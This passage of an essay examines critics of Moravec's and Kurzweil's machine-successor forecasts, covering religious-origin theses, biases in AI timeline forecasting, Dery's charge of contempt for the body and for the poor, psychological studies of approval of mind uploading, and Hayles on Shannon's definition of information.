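Noble's claim about human needs also goes too far. By the 1990s geneticists could isolate the genes for certain inherited diseases, and families that carry those diseases have a basic need for that knowledge. A project led by a visionary can therefore be useful to people who don't share the vision.

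### Moravec and Kurzweil beside the Book of Revelation

Robert Geraci, the religion scholar who studied how Moravec's ideas spread, asked more narrowly than Noble whether popular books on robotics share a structure with ancient apocalyptic writing, such as Revelation, the letters of Paul and the Jewish books known as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in the early tradition. Its writers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a new heavenly one, and expected God to transform people so that they could live there in purified bodies.

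He found all three in Moravec and Kurzweil. The ancient writers addressed good people suffering under evil powers, while in the modern books minds suffer under slow, forgetful bodies that die. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Cyberspace replaces God's kingdom. Uploaded people get machine bodies and eventually do without bodies, and the dead return as simulations accurate enough to count as the same people. Ancient writers believed that God had fixed the course of events, a role Moravec and Kurzweil give to evolution and the steady growth of computing power. Kurzweil calls the transition the Singularity, a moment when machine intelligence quickly surpasses human intelligence and changes society in ways nobody can predict.

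In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) see an "obvious influence" in the order of events too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's forecast, people enjoy a comfortable retirement on Earth before machine minds spread through space.

This last parallel is weaker than it looks, because Moravec derived his first stage from economics, with taxes on the robot companies paying for the pensions. Nearly any forecast of gradual change will have a middle period that is more pleasant than the present and less strange than the end. The Frailest Thing also names one of the large differences, which is that the religion of technology has no last judgment. In Revelation God separates the righteous from the wicked, whereas in Moravec's version of space,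 neighbours eat those who are too slow to keep up.

Geraci used Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, the country's indigenous tradition, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured things. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. A culture can therefore bring religion into robotics without promising escape from the body, which supports Geraci's view that the Western vision owes something to its religious surroundings. But two cultures are a small sample and differ in much besides religion, and Geraci himself asked for considerably more data.

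Geraci's findings in laboratories count against Noble's thesis that religion drives the technology. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's own university, many people there told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He concluded that Western robotics research mostly does not, and cannot, depend on such promises. The promises had more influence over publicity and policy. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the apocalyptic books. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and in 2007 a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a report. Geraci's evidence fits Noble's thesis much less well than it fits a modest one, that an old religious story helps to promote the technology.

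How much of this counts as religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's, which defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but it is so broad that Midgley's books about people and other animals nearly fit it too. In *In Algorithms We Trust*, Schradle instead describes current attitudes to AI as magical thinking, and argues that the usual distinctions between religion, science and magic fail to account for them.

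Theologians have made the comparison too, but they object that the prophets of AI are not Christian enough, whereas Noble finds them still too Christian. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life through Information Technology?*, calls the work of Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler "techno-theology" because they expect information technology to save both the individual and the cosmos. He would set human creativity within God's. The Frailest Thing classifies the religion of technology as a Christian heresy that keeps the immortal soul but drops divine grace and the resurrection of the body. These critics agree that the hope is religious but disagree about what is wrong with it, so calling it religious can't settle its worth.

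### Did progress inherit its hope from Christianity?

An older dispute lies behind Noble's argument, over the secularisation thesis, the claim that a modern idea such as progress is a religious idea with God removed. Karl Löwith, a German philosopher whom the Nazis had driven into exile, gave the thesis a classic statement in *Meaning in History* (1949), working backwards from nineteenth-century thinkers such as Marx and Hegel to Augustine and the Bible. He argued that the Greeks saw events as moving in cycles and did not look for a final purpose in them, while Jews and Christians saw history as moving towards fulfilment. Modern believers in progress, on his account, kept this direction but gave up the God who had guaranteed it. Joachim of Fiore is important to this account, as he is to Noble's, because he moved the fulfilment into history itself, where later revolutionaries could try to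 bring it about.

Hans Blumenberg argued in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that calling an idea secularised requires the same kind of evidence as saying that a state secularised a monastery's land. With land, anyone can identify the property, its old owner and the transfer. With an idea, a historian must identify some content that stayed constant as it passed from religious to secular thought, and a likeness is not enough. Blumenberg thought that the likeness between eschatology and progress hid a basic difference. Eschatology describes an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas progress extends into the future a process that people can already see at work. He traced the idea of progress to ordinary experience, such as that of astronomers, who needed observations from many generations, and of seventeenth-century writers, who argued over whether they could surpass the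 ancients.

He also explained why the two look alike. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. After its answer lost authority, people kept asking, and the modest idea of progress had to expand to take that answer's place. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation".

Both parts of Blumenberg's account fit Moravec. The curve of falling computer prices is progress in Blumenberg's sense, since anyone could extend it from past data. The universe of pure thought goes far beyond any such curve and gives a purpose to everything that came before it. Moravec could have reached this idea without inheriting anything from Joachim, because a materialist who takes up the old question of what everything has been for is likely to give an answer about as sweeping as the old one.

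This reply is less of a problem for Noble than for Löwith, because Noble mainly claims that technologists never removed God. He can point to astronauts who were religious. But most of the people from AI he cites profess no faith, so he has to argue, as Löwith did, that their ideas come from religion because they resemble it. Blumenberg's demand for evidence of a transfer applies to that part of Noble's book.

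### What an origin can prove

Even if the forecasts were proven to have religious origins, that would not show that they are false. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Johannes Kepler, Robert Boyle, Newton and James Clerk Maxwell, all of whom Noble discusses, were devout, and some of them believed that their science revealed God's design, but their laws are no less accurate for that. Physicists were right to assess Dyson's hopes for eternal life by checking his assumptions and his arithmetic.

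It can still be useful for people to know where their aims came from. A wish for endless thought can't be true or false as a forecast can, and people often can't say why they have it. Someone who rejects Christianity and learns that this wish closely resembles a Christian one has a reason to ask whether they would still hold it after examining it. They might, since many people who have never heard of the Book of Revelation also want to avoid death.

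The source of a belief also matters when the only ground for it is the believer's judgement, as is often the case with forecasts of AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected many of these forecasts and concluded that they rest almost wholly on expert judgement. Even forecasts that start from a trend in computing power usually assume, without support, that a machine with the capacity of a brain will soon have a mind. That follows only if building a mind requires no new insight. Moravec's forecast has this weakness. A forecaster's hopes could easily influence such an assumption, and a person who wants to live for ever might well expect the necessary technology to arrive in time.

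### Just in time for the forecaster

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, raised this suspicion in 1993 in a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had supervised her research, heard the talk, and Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reproduces his account. Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the date each had predicted against the year that person would turn seventy. Brooks recalled that the years matched for every one of them.

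Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned the observation into a general rule on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same tendency with other technologies. The rule is that favourable predictions cluster at the Maes-Garreau Point, the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's own evidence was thin. About half of the Singularity forecasts he gathered placed the event within the forecaster's lifetime, and he had to assume that everyone would live to 100. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data for the original plot.

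Moravec fits the rule only loosely. He turned seventy in 2018, and his timetable had robots reaching human brainpower in the 2030s. He would have to live a long time to benefit, but not impossibly long.

Armstrong and Sotala had a much larger collection, 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and assembled by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted arrival of AI with the predictor's expected date of death for the 55 predictions where they could estimate it. The two dates fell within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases, or 22 percent. If the gaps had been spread evenly over the sixty years that their graph covers, about a sixth would have fallen in that range.

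AI Impacts later tried another method on a newer version of the same collection. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old forecaster would predict it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

These checks weaken the general rule but don't quite apply to Maes's claim, because they concern human-level AI and she was talking about uploading. AI Impacts points out that people who hope to escape death have a direct reason to want uploading soon, whereas human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death. So the most interesting version of the suspicion rests on one audience member's memory of a conference talk.

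Armstrong and Sotala worked at institutes that took the Singularity seriously, so they had some interest in clearing their colleagues of wishful thinking, but their other results were unflattering. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a very similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes forecasters' work seem relevant and can't embarrass them before they retire. If so, professional temptation could explain the pattern without any longing for immortality. The date Moravec gave in 1989 for a supercomputer to match the brain falls in the same range, although he did show his calculation.

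Enthusiasm may also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median person working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that area. People who think a goal is near are more likely to work on it. But people working on AGI may also know more about it, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

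None of this justifies dismissing today's forecasts on the ground that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly mainly because they got no feedback on their guesses about a machine that had never existed. Forecasters can now watch capable systems improve from month to month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views on AGI of a panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records. It also reports the panel's near-term predictions for a benchmark from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Those predictions can soon be checked against results, which makes it easier to see whether a panellist's hopes have skewed them.

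### The same charge against the warnings

Noble and Geraci wrote about people who looked forward to machine successors. Others now make the charge of disguised religion against people who dread them. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), compared the belief that AI could kill everyone to the apocalyptic cults of Western history, and asked what evidence could refute it. Peter Thiel, another investor, takes prophecy seriously. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he suggested that an Antichrist could win power by warning of catastrophes, including runaway AI. Both men have money in AI companies, so anyone who judges arguments by their origins would have to discount theirs too.

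In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised hopes and fears about AI together. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres treat them as one tradition, behind both the race to build AGI and much of the talk about making it safe. Like Noble, they argue from the origins of the ideas, but they trace them to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.

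Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the TESCREAL label lumps together movements whose members disagree about a great deal. Calling a warning false because its intellectual ancestors were eugenicists or monks would also be a genetic fallacy. But Gebru and Torres have another argument that doesn't depend on the movements' origins. They say that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test one with a defined task.

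In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticizes Kurzweil's Singularity, plans for cities on Mars and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. He describes a belief in salvation through technology that treats every problem as an engineering problem, enriches the people who hold it and promises them release from all limits. His case is stronger than Noble's because he also examines whether the predictions could come true and argues, for instance, that exponential trends always end.

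Someone who worries about AI could accept nearly all of this, because the basic warning requires only that people build systems they cannot control, with aims they did not intend. It does not depend on believing in immortality, the settlement of Mars or endless exponential growth. Some people who give the warning also come from outside the movements in the bundle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, became alarmed late in their careers as they watched their own field advance. Their history doesn't prove them right, but it shows that people can fear AI without sharing the bundle's beliefs.

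Wishful thinking also explains the warnings poorly, since a person who longs to live for ever has no motive to predict that machines will kill everybody soon. To test for wishful thinking, AI Impacts proposed checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it early. Fear may distort forecasts too. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety lies at the root of both the hope and the despair in apocalyptic visions of AI. To test whether fear distorts forecasts, someone would have to compare forecasters' fears with the dates they predict, as Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with life expectancy.

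Andreessen's demand for evidence does not depend on the comparison with cults, and it applies to the hopeful as much as to the fearful. Armstrong and Sotala suggested meeting it by working out what any claim about AI implies about how machines will behave. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is already a claim about behaviour. Armstrong and Sotala also cite a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems of very different designs would tend towards certain potentially dangerous behaviours. Researchers can look for those behaviours in the systems they build.

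## Did contempt for the body and for ordinary people drive the vision?

Noble traced the hope for machine successors to the Middle Ages, while Mark Dery was more interested in what that hope allowed people to ignore in the 1990s. His book *Escape Velocity* is named for the speed at which an object breaks free of a planet's gravity, and Dery found a wish to break free among cyber-hippies, technopagans, industrial musicians, performance artists and roboticists. Kirkus Reviews singled out his phrase for what they shared, "the rhetoric of escape velocity", which combined loathing of the body with a dream of transcendence through computers.

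Dery accused the enthusiasts of despising both the body and the people who would be unable to leave their bodies behind, though either charge could be true without the other.

### The theology of the ejector seat

Dery called the forecasts of Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge "a theology of the ejector seat". *Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'* (Clarke, 1996) describes the belief he was attacking, that human minds will move onto the computer network and then off the planet so soon that it does not matter if people use up the Earth through overpopulation, pollution and the exhaustion of its resources. Dery thought this belief dangerous as well as false, because most people would have no means of escape. He asked how the coming changes would affect destitute old people in South Central Los Angeles, or unemployed school dropouts in the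 suburbs of Long Island.

Dery's argument would apply even if uploading were possible. Poverty, illness and pollution harm people through their bodies, and governments and employers exercise power over people the same way. Dery located power in "the physical bodies of the governed" and did not expect that to change soon. People who come to see bodies as temporary may start to see these harms as temporary too, and stop trying to do anything about them.

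Dery saw the same evasion in people who had no interest in uploading. In *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*, an e-mail interview with Lovink (1996), he attacked the free-market futurists of *Wired* for entrusting everybody's future to business, and New Age enthusiasts for pinning their hopes on a "millennial blastoff". He wanted to bring the discussion of technology back to "the noisy, dirty here and now".

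Dery had little evidence that the dream of leaving affected how anyone treated the Earth. Clarke, an Australian consultant on information technology, complained that Dery had treated scattered "outliers" as a trend. When Lovink asked how seriously he took such visions, Dery said he took them as seriously as powerful people did, and pointed to the enormous lecture fees of the management writer Tom Peters and the futurist George Gilder. Those fees show that companies liked to hear about free markets, but not that they cared about uploading.

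### Stelarc's obsolete body

The last and longest chapter of Dery's *Escape Velocity* is subtitled "Obsolete Bodies and Posthuman Beings". The first phrase echoes Stelarc, an Australian performance artist whose work Dery examines earlier in the book. Stelarc hung himself from hooks through his skin, wore a robotic third hand operated with his abdominal muscles, and let an internet audience move his limbs by electrical stimulation.

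Stelarc (1990) wrote in *Prosthetics, Robotics and Remote Existence* that "the body is obsolete". He argued that it survives only weeks without food, days without water and minutes without oxygen, and that surgeons struggle to replace its failing organs because it has no modular parts and its immune system overreacts. He concluded that people should stop perpetuating the species by reproduction and start redesigning the individual, though he allowed that this might be either "the height of technological folly" or the highest of human realisations. In a text that Ars Electronica published in 1992, he said it no longer made sense to see the body as a site for the psyche or the social, and that the body could attain "planetary escape velocity" if treated as an object to design.

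Lovink thought Dery was treating Stelarc unfairly. He said the work was plainly about how people absorb technology and power, and that it showed an aspect of reality. Dery answered that Stelarc resisted symbolic readings and presented his performances as research towards a real merger of humans and machines. Dery therefore took the proposed improvements literally and asked Richard Restak, a neuropsychiatrist, whether they could work. Restak rejected them on medical grounds. He also called them pathological fantasies of world destruction, but that charge adds nothing to the medical objection.

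Dery objected most strongly to the idea that a body could stop being social. He called for "a politics of posthumanism", and said that feminist writing about the body, debates over the ethics of biotechnology and green criticism of endless growth all bear on proposals like Stelarc's. Somebody would have to pay for a redesigned body, for example, and decide which changes counted as improvements. Dery did little more than call for this politics. Clarke noticed that Dery faulted the founders of the magazine *Mondo 2000* for having no wish to "change the system", but then only described and interpreted things himself.

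Stelarc is also a poor example of someone who wants to escape the body. Goodall's *Thinking the body aloud* treats his slogan that the body is obsolete as part of a long experiment in which he thinks aloud alongside his performances. By 2002 Stelarc was saying that the body is obsolete in form and function but that "we cannot operate disembodied". He wanted to rebuild the body, and his performances kept it at the centre of attention.

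### "But I would"

Moravec gave Dery much better evidence for the charge of contempt for people. In 1993 Dery asked him about the social and economic implications of the robots he was forecasting. As Goertzel quotes the exchange, Moravec replied that these were "largely irrelevant". He said people's actions made no difference because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He added that life on Earth had always involved misery, terrible deaths and failure, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over".

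Moravec then asked whether it matters to anyone now that the dinosaurs are extinct. Goertzel paraphrases him as saying that superintelligent robots will be just as uninterested in humans, whom they will see as a failed experiment, and that some people and cultures are already worse failures than others. Dery said he would not draw a "homology", a biological term for likeness due to shared ancestry, between failed strains of reptile and people on the lowest rungs of the economic ladder. Moravec replied, "But I would."

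Moravec's dinosaur comparison does not answer Dery's question. People today do not mourn the dinosaurs, but Dery was asking about the people who would live through the change, and their lives matter to them whatever their successors think. Moravec's standard would also dismiss the robots, since something else may one day replace them. And the poor are not poor because of natural selection, but largely because of where they were born and how their societies distribute wealth, and societies can change that distribution.

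In his conversation with Blair at about the same time, Moravec sounded far more humane. Blair asked what would happen to the Third World when industry no longer needed workers. Moravec thought that a lack of skills held poor countries back, and that automated industry would make local skills matter less. A robot company that settled in a country would have to pay taxes to the people there, who could live on them as Kuwait's citizens live on oil. International rules, perhaps made through United Nations agencies or the World Bank, would protect countries that could not protect themselves. Companies would also distribute hand-held teaching machines and eventually robot tutors. People would not need the education for jobs, but it would bring them into the world community.

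Blair suggested that labour-saving machines never deliver the better life they promise. Moravec disagreed, but he said that when a few people own a new technology, others have to counter the resulting inequality. In the industrial revolution, factory owners did very well while workers did terribly, until unions spread the work and its benefits. He thought unions were no longer an effective remedy, so he favoured redistribution.

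Moravec proposed a policy for sharing the gains of automation, while Dery only raised the question. The policy was optimistic, because it depended on people keeping control of companies that no longer needed them. But Moravec would hardly have worked it out if he had simply felt contempt for the poor.

Goertzel says that Moravec was playing devil's advocate with Dery, but he gives no evidence for this and did not suggest it when he first described the exchange to the Extropians' mailing list. In that message, *Re: Extropianism in the media*, Goertzel (1996) summarised Moravec's answer about the billions of people without computers as "tough luck for them". Moravec may have enjoyed provoking an interviewer, but he still held the underlying view in 2026, when he described the replacement of humanity as a natural handover between generations.

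Moravec was more likely talking about two different periods. He cared how people lived during the decades of retirement he foresaw, and he thought that none of it would matter to the far future. These views are compatible, but the second gives living people no reason to accept the outcome, and in the rocket comparison they have value only for launching something else.

After the interview, Blair printed an excerpt from Moravec's next book that is more disturbing than the remark about the rocket. In it, a bubble of cyberspace, matter that machines have converted into computers, spreads through the universe as fast as any warning could travel. It absorbs starships and entire alien biospheres, "memorizing the old universe as it consumes it". The inhabitants may carry on as simulations without knowing that anything has happened. Moravec presents this as a gain for them, because they will be more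 secure as valued parts of powerful machine minds. He shows no hatred of these beings, but he never considers asking whether they want this.

### The Extropians' reaction

The charge of contempt fits some of the Extropians better than it fits Moravec, who at least wanted to tax the robot companies. Goertzel was new to their list in August 1996. He had first heard of the group from Dery's *Escape Velocity*, which he had used as a textbook for a course at Rutgers University. He told members that the book was well researched and that he shared much of Dery's scepticism about the "antisocial" aspects of transhumanism, though he was keener on uploading than Dery.

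Around that time Goertzel also suggested to the list that compassion is an ethical universal and that not all human dealings are, or should be, economic. He recalled in 2000 that a few members flamed him, some sent impassioned refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, and then everyone returned to their earlier discussion. He left when his free month ended and continuing required a subscription.

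One rebuffed newcomer's memory is weak evidence about a movement with thousands of readers. Max More, the group's founder, had written that the ideal Extropian would "exude benevolence". Goertzel also knew a member, Sasha Chislenko, who said, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. But Chislenko himself was unfailingly generous and gave his ideas away. Goertzel objected more to the doctrine than to the people. He thought libertarians could plausibly argue that free markets would help the poor, but the Extropians gave this argument so little attention that he wondered whether they took it seriously.

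### Did the enthusiasts loathe the body?

Other critics shared Dery's charge of loathing. Roszak (2000), in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, quotes the critic Mark Slouka, who in 1995 found "a fear and loathing of the natural world" behind the talk of uploading. Roszak's best evidence comes from Robert Jastrow, a NASA scientist who in 1984 imagined a brain inside a computer, "liberated from the weakness of the mortal flesh". But Roszak also suspected a hunger to transcend the flesh behind people's excitement at ordering pizza online, and if that counts as evidence, it is hard to say what would count against the charge. Muri (2003), in *Of Shit and the Soul*, counts the vanishing or irrelevant body among the most pervasive themes in both the theory and the fiction of cyberculture.

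The main evidence against Moravec is his complaint that he had "very insistent drives" that took enormous effort to satisfy and were "never completely appeased". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes this and concludes that he and Kurzweil share "a deep resentment of the human body". But Moravec is complaining about having desires, as a monk or a dieter might.

Other passages in the same essay suggest that both men wanted more from bodies. Moravec imagined a robot shaped like a bush, with fingers that branch into smaller fingers down to a microscopic scale, and he admired the "perpetual gracefulness" with which its trillion limbs would move. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would prefer virtual sex because it would be better and safer. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* quotes a *Wired* profile that describes the Extropians as wanting greatly increased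 "physical powers" along with better memories and intellects.

The New Atlantis makes a better argument about where such wishes lead. The machine future attracts people because its prophets describe it in terms of things that people want. But love and curiosity are human characteristics, and there are no grounds to assume that the successors would have them. Someone who hopes to lose his drives therefore can't assume that he would enjoy the result.

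Moravec had considered a version of this problem in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay that *Extropy* printed in 1993. He argued that human beings need a sense of having a body. A person who floats for hours in a dark, silent tank of water at body temperature begins to hallucinate, because the mind strains to find a signal where there is none. An uploaded mind would also hallucinate unless it received consistent sensations and could move, through either a robot body or a simulated one. Moravec expected uploaded people to do without physical bodies much of the time but almost always to keep the illusion of having one.

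Moravec thought the illusion would be expensive. He compared an uploaded human among artificial minds to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. The human would have to translate every piece of data into something that looked like a physical object, while the artificial minds dealt with it directly. To keep up, people would replace parts of their minds with programs bought from the machines, until no trace of a body remained. At that point, he said, the result could no longer be considered human.

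He gave Blair a similar explanation for the robots near Earth, which are surrounded by others with no room to expand and can compete only by having more interesting ideas. They turn their matter into computers because it is worth more for thinking than for labour. In both forecasts, machines give up their bodies because of competition, not disgust. Dery waited until near the end of his book to raise the separate question of whether a mind can do without a body at all.

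Dery felt the attraction of the fantasy too. He asked "Who hasn't dreamed of disembodied barrel rolls" through cyberspace, and what writer would not want a mind that held the whole of human knowledge. He especially liked the writer O.B. Hardison's image of a human consciousness gliding through deep space in a probe, and called it "magnificently lonely". If Dery could enjoy the idea of leaving his body without hating his body, the people he criticised could too.

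Dery set two novels against the fantasy. In Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man*, a man uploaded against his will realises that he will never again hold his wife and child. Dery ended *Escape Velocity* with a scene from Pat Cadigan's *Synners* in which Gabe, a character adrift in cyberspace, can't remember what having a body feels like. He wants to scream but has nothing to scream with. Rheingold's online notice of Dery's book, also titled *Escape Velocity*, reproduces the scene. Moravec's simulated body would help Gabe but not Platt's character, who has lost his family and never agreed to go. Platt's scene therefore supports Dery's worry about power better than his worry about the body.

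### Disgust, purity and approval of uploading

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), psychologists in Helsinki, found that people who are easily disgusted approve less of mind uploading, the reverse of what we would expect if disgust with the body drew people to it. Their paper, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, reports four studies with 952 participants in all. In the pilot, 268 Americans filled in questionnaires about disgust, moral values, religion and science fiction. They then read a story based on Moravec's, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then judged what he had done.

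Participants who valued purity, and those more sensitive to sexual disgust, were more likely to condemn the uploading. The researchers also varied where the mind was sent (an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee) and whether the original body lived, but concluded that these details did not explain their results. According to the paper, Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, openly appealed to his own disgust when he condemned the technology.

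Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who were anxious about death were also more accepting. So were people who condemned suicide, which suggests they saw the scientist as surviving. These findings fit Midgley's guess that the real aim is to avoid death much better than they fit the idea that the motive is hatred of the body.

Michael Laakasuo, who led the research, has not settled on an explanation for the link with sexual disgust. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a University of Helsinki announcement, he suggested that people were reacting to the loss of sexual reproduction, since uploaded minds could multiply by dividing, like amoebas. He later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeated the result "over and over again"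 and could not make sense of it.

The studies test Dery's charge only indirectly. Someone who is disgusted by some kinds of sex may still be content with having a body. The participants were members of the public judging a fictional scientist, and people who build robots or write manifestos may differ from them.

The effects are also modest where the team gives their size. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,007 people and measured approval on a scale from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among participants who thought that consciousness ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. This is a difficulty for extending Noble's thesis to the general public, because the people closest to the old religious hope approved least of the new one. Participants who felt that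 their lives mattered in the larger scheme also approved less, but the correlation was −0.19, so differences in that feeling account for less than 4 percent of the differences in approval. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory because they did not preregister them.

One finding comes closer to supporting the charge of contempt for other people. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) reports that Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts approval of mind uploading. But approval is also associated with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone's welfare.

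## Can a mind be separated from its body as information?

While Dery was mainly concerned with what the dream of leaving the body allowed people to ignore, N. Katherine Hayles wanted to know how anyone had come to think that leaving was possible. Hayles says her book *How We Became Posthuman* began with "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare", Moravec's account of uploading. She could not understand how someone so obviously intelligent believed that a mind could leave its body, or that it would be the same mind in a completely different medium. Then she noticed the belief elsewhere. In the 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener had proposed that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being, which is much how the characters in *Star Trek* travel. Marvin Minsky suggested in a lecture that people would soon be able to extract memories from a brain and load them, unchanged,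 onto computer disks.

Hayles spent six years tracing the origins of the belief that a mind can be separated from its body as information. She traces it to a definition of information that American engineers adopted in the late 1940s. She objects to the way other people came to treat a quantity that engineers calculate as a substance that can flow from one body to another, but she doesn't object to the definition itself.

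### Shannon's measure

Claude Shannon worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. A telephone line has to carry anything a customer might say, so its designers need a measure of information that does not depend on what customers mean. In 1948 Shannon published one that depends only on which messages a source could have sent and how likely each was.

Hayles explains the idea with an example adapted from Wiener, who worked out a similar measure. A bookmaker suspects that the police are tapping his telephone, so his clients place their bets by pressing 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a race with 32 horses, the first question is whether the horse's number is between 1 and 16. Each answer halves the field, so five answers leave only one horse, and the choice takes five binary digits, or bits. Likewise, one of eight equally likely messages carries 3 bits. The messages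 could be about horses, the weather or marriage, and could travel as ink or electrical pulses, and each would still carry 3 bits.

A source's messages are usually not equally likely. Shannon's formula for the average information per message is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of a message and Σ means adding up the results for all the messages. If a source has four messages with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the first carries 1 bit, the second carries 2, and the other two carry 3 each. Weighting these figures by their probabilities gives an average of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely messages. An engineer can send an average of only 1.75 binary digits per message by coding the most common message as 0, the next as 10, and the other two as 110 and 111.

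The formula leaves out both the meaning of a message and the material that carries it. Hayles calls leaving them out "an appropriate and sensible decision" in its context, because Shannon and Wiener wanted a quantity that would keep its value when a message moved from one situation to another. She also credits Shannon with restraint. When the researcher Alex Bavelas applied the measure to communication within groups, Shannon told him he did not see a close connection between the two. Engineers look for the best way to encode a message, whereas Bavelas was asking what people should say and to whom.

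### MacKay and the Macy conferences

Shannon made that remark at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the new science of control and communication in animals and machines. Hayles dates the conferences from 1943 to 1954, although Information Philosopher's *Conferences on Information Theory* lists the first in March 1946. The meetings brought together engineers, neurophysiologists, psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists, who sketched ideas for discussion instead of reading finished papers. Participants often borrowed one another's terms, and a term with an exact meaning in one field became a metaphor in another. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, for example, used Shannon's word "information" to discuss initiation rituals.

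Donald MacKay, a British researcher, presented a rival definition of information at the seventh conference. He called Shannon's quantity selective information, because it measures a choice from a set of possible messages. MacKay thought that communication also requires structural information, which tells the receiver how to interpret a message. For example, a speaker whose joke gets no laughs may add, "That's a joke." This remark is also selected from the things the speaker could have said, but it changes how listeners understand what came before. MacKay compared selective information to choosing a folder from a drawer, and structural information to adding a drawer to the cabinet.

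MacKay proposed to measure structural information by the change a message makes in its receiver. Hayles contrasts this with Shannon's measure using the remark "It's raining", which is news to someone in a windowless office but a feeble joke to someone standing in the rain with the speaker. On her account, Shannon's measure gives the remark the same value in both cases, whereas MacKay's gives it different values.

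This slightly understates what Shannon's measure can do, because its probabilities can be the receiver's own. If it rains a quarter of the time, the remark gives the office worker 2 bits. The companion in the rain already assigns rain a probability of 1, so the remark gives them no information. Shannon suggested much the same to Bavelas, proposing "subjective probabilities" for information in a human mind, though Hayles notes that it was unclear how anyone would calculate them. But no choice of probabilities would explain why the second remark is ironic, so MacKay was right that interpretation needs something more.

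Engineers chose Shannon's definition because they could calculate with it. They would have needed a mathematical model of what happens in a person's mind, and a way to measure it, to use MacKay's. They would also have faced a regress, because an observer who examines the receiver also changes, so a second observer would have to examine the first, and so on. Hayles shows that many of the physical scientists at the conferences feared that this would make their work subjective. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie added to this fear by interpreting his colleagues' criticisms of his theories as unconscious resistance. MacKay's work remained the foundation of a British school of information theory, but American textbooks taught Shannon's version. Hayles concludes that the choice was neither arbitrary nor inevitable.

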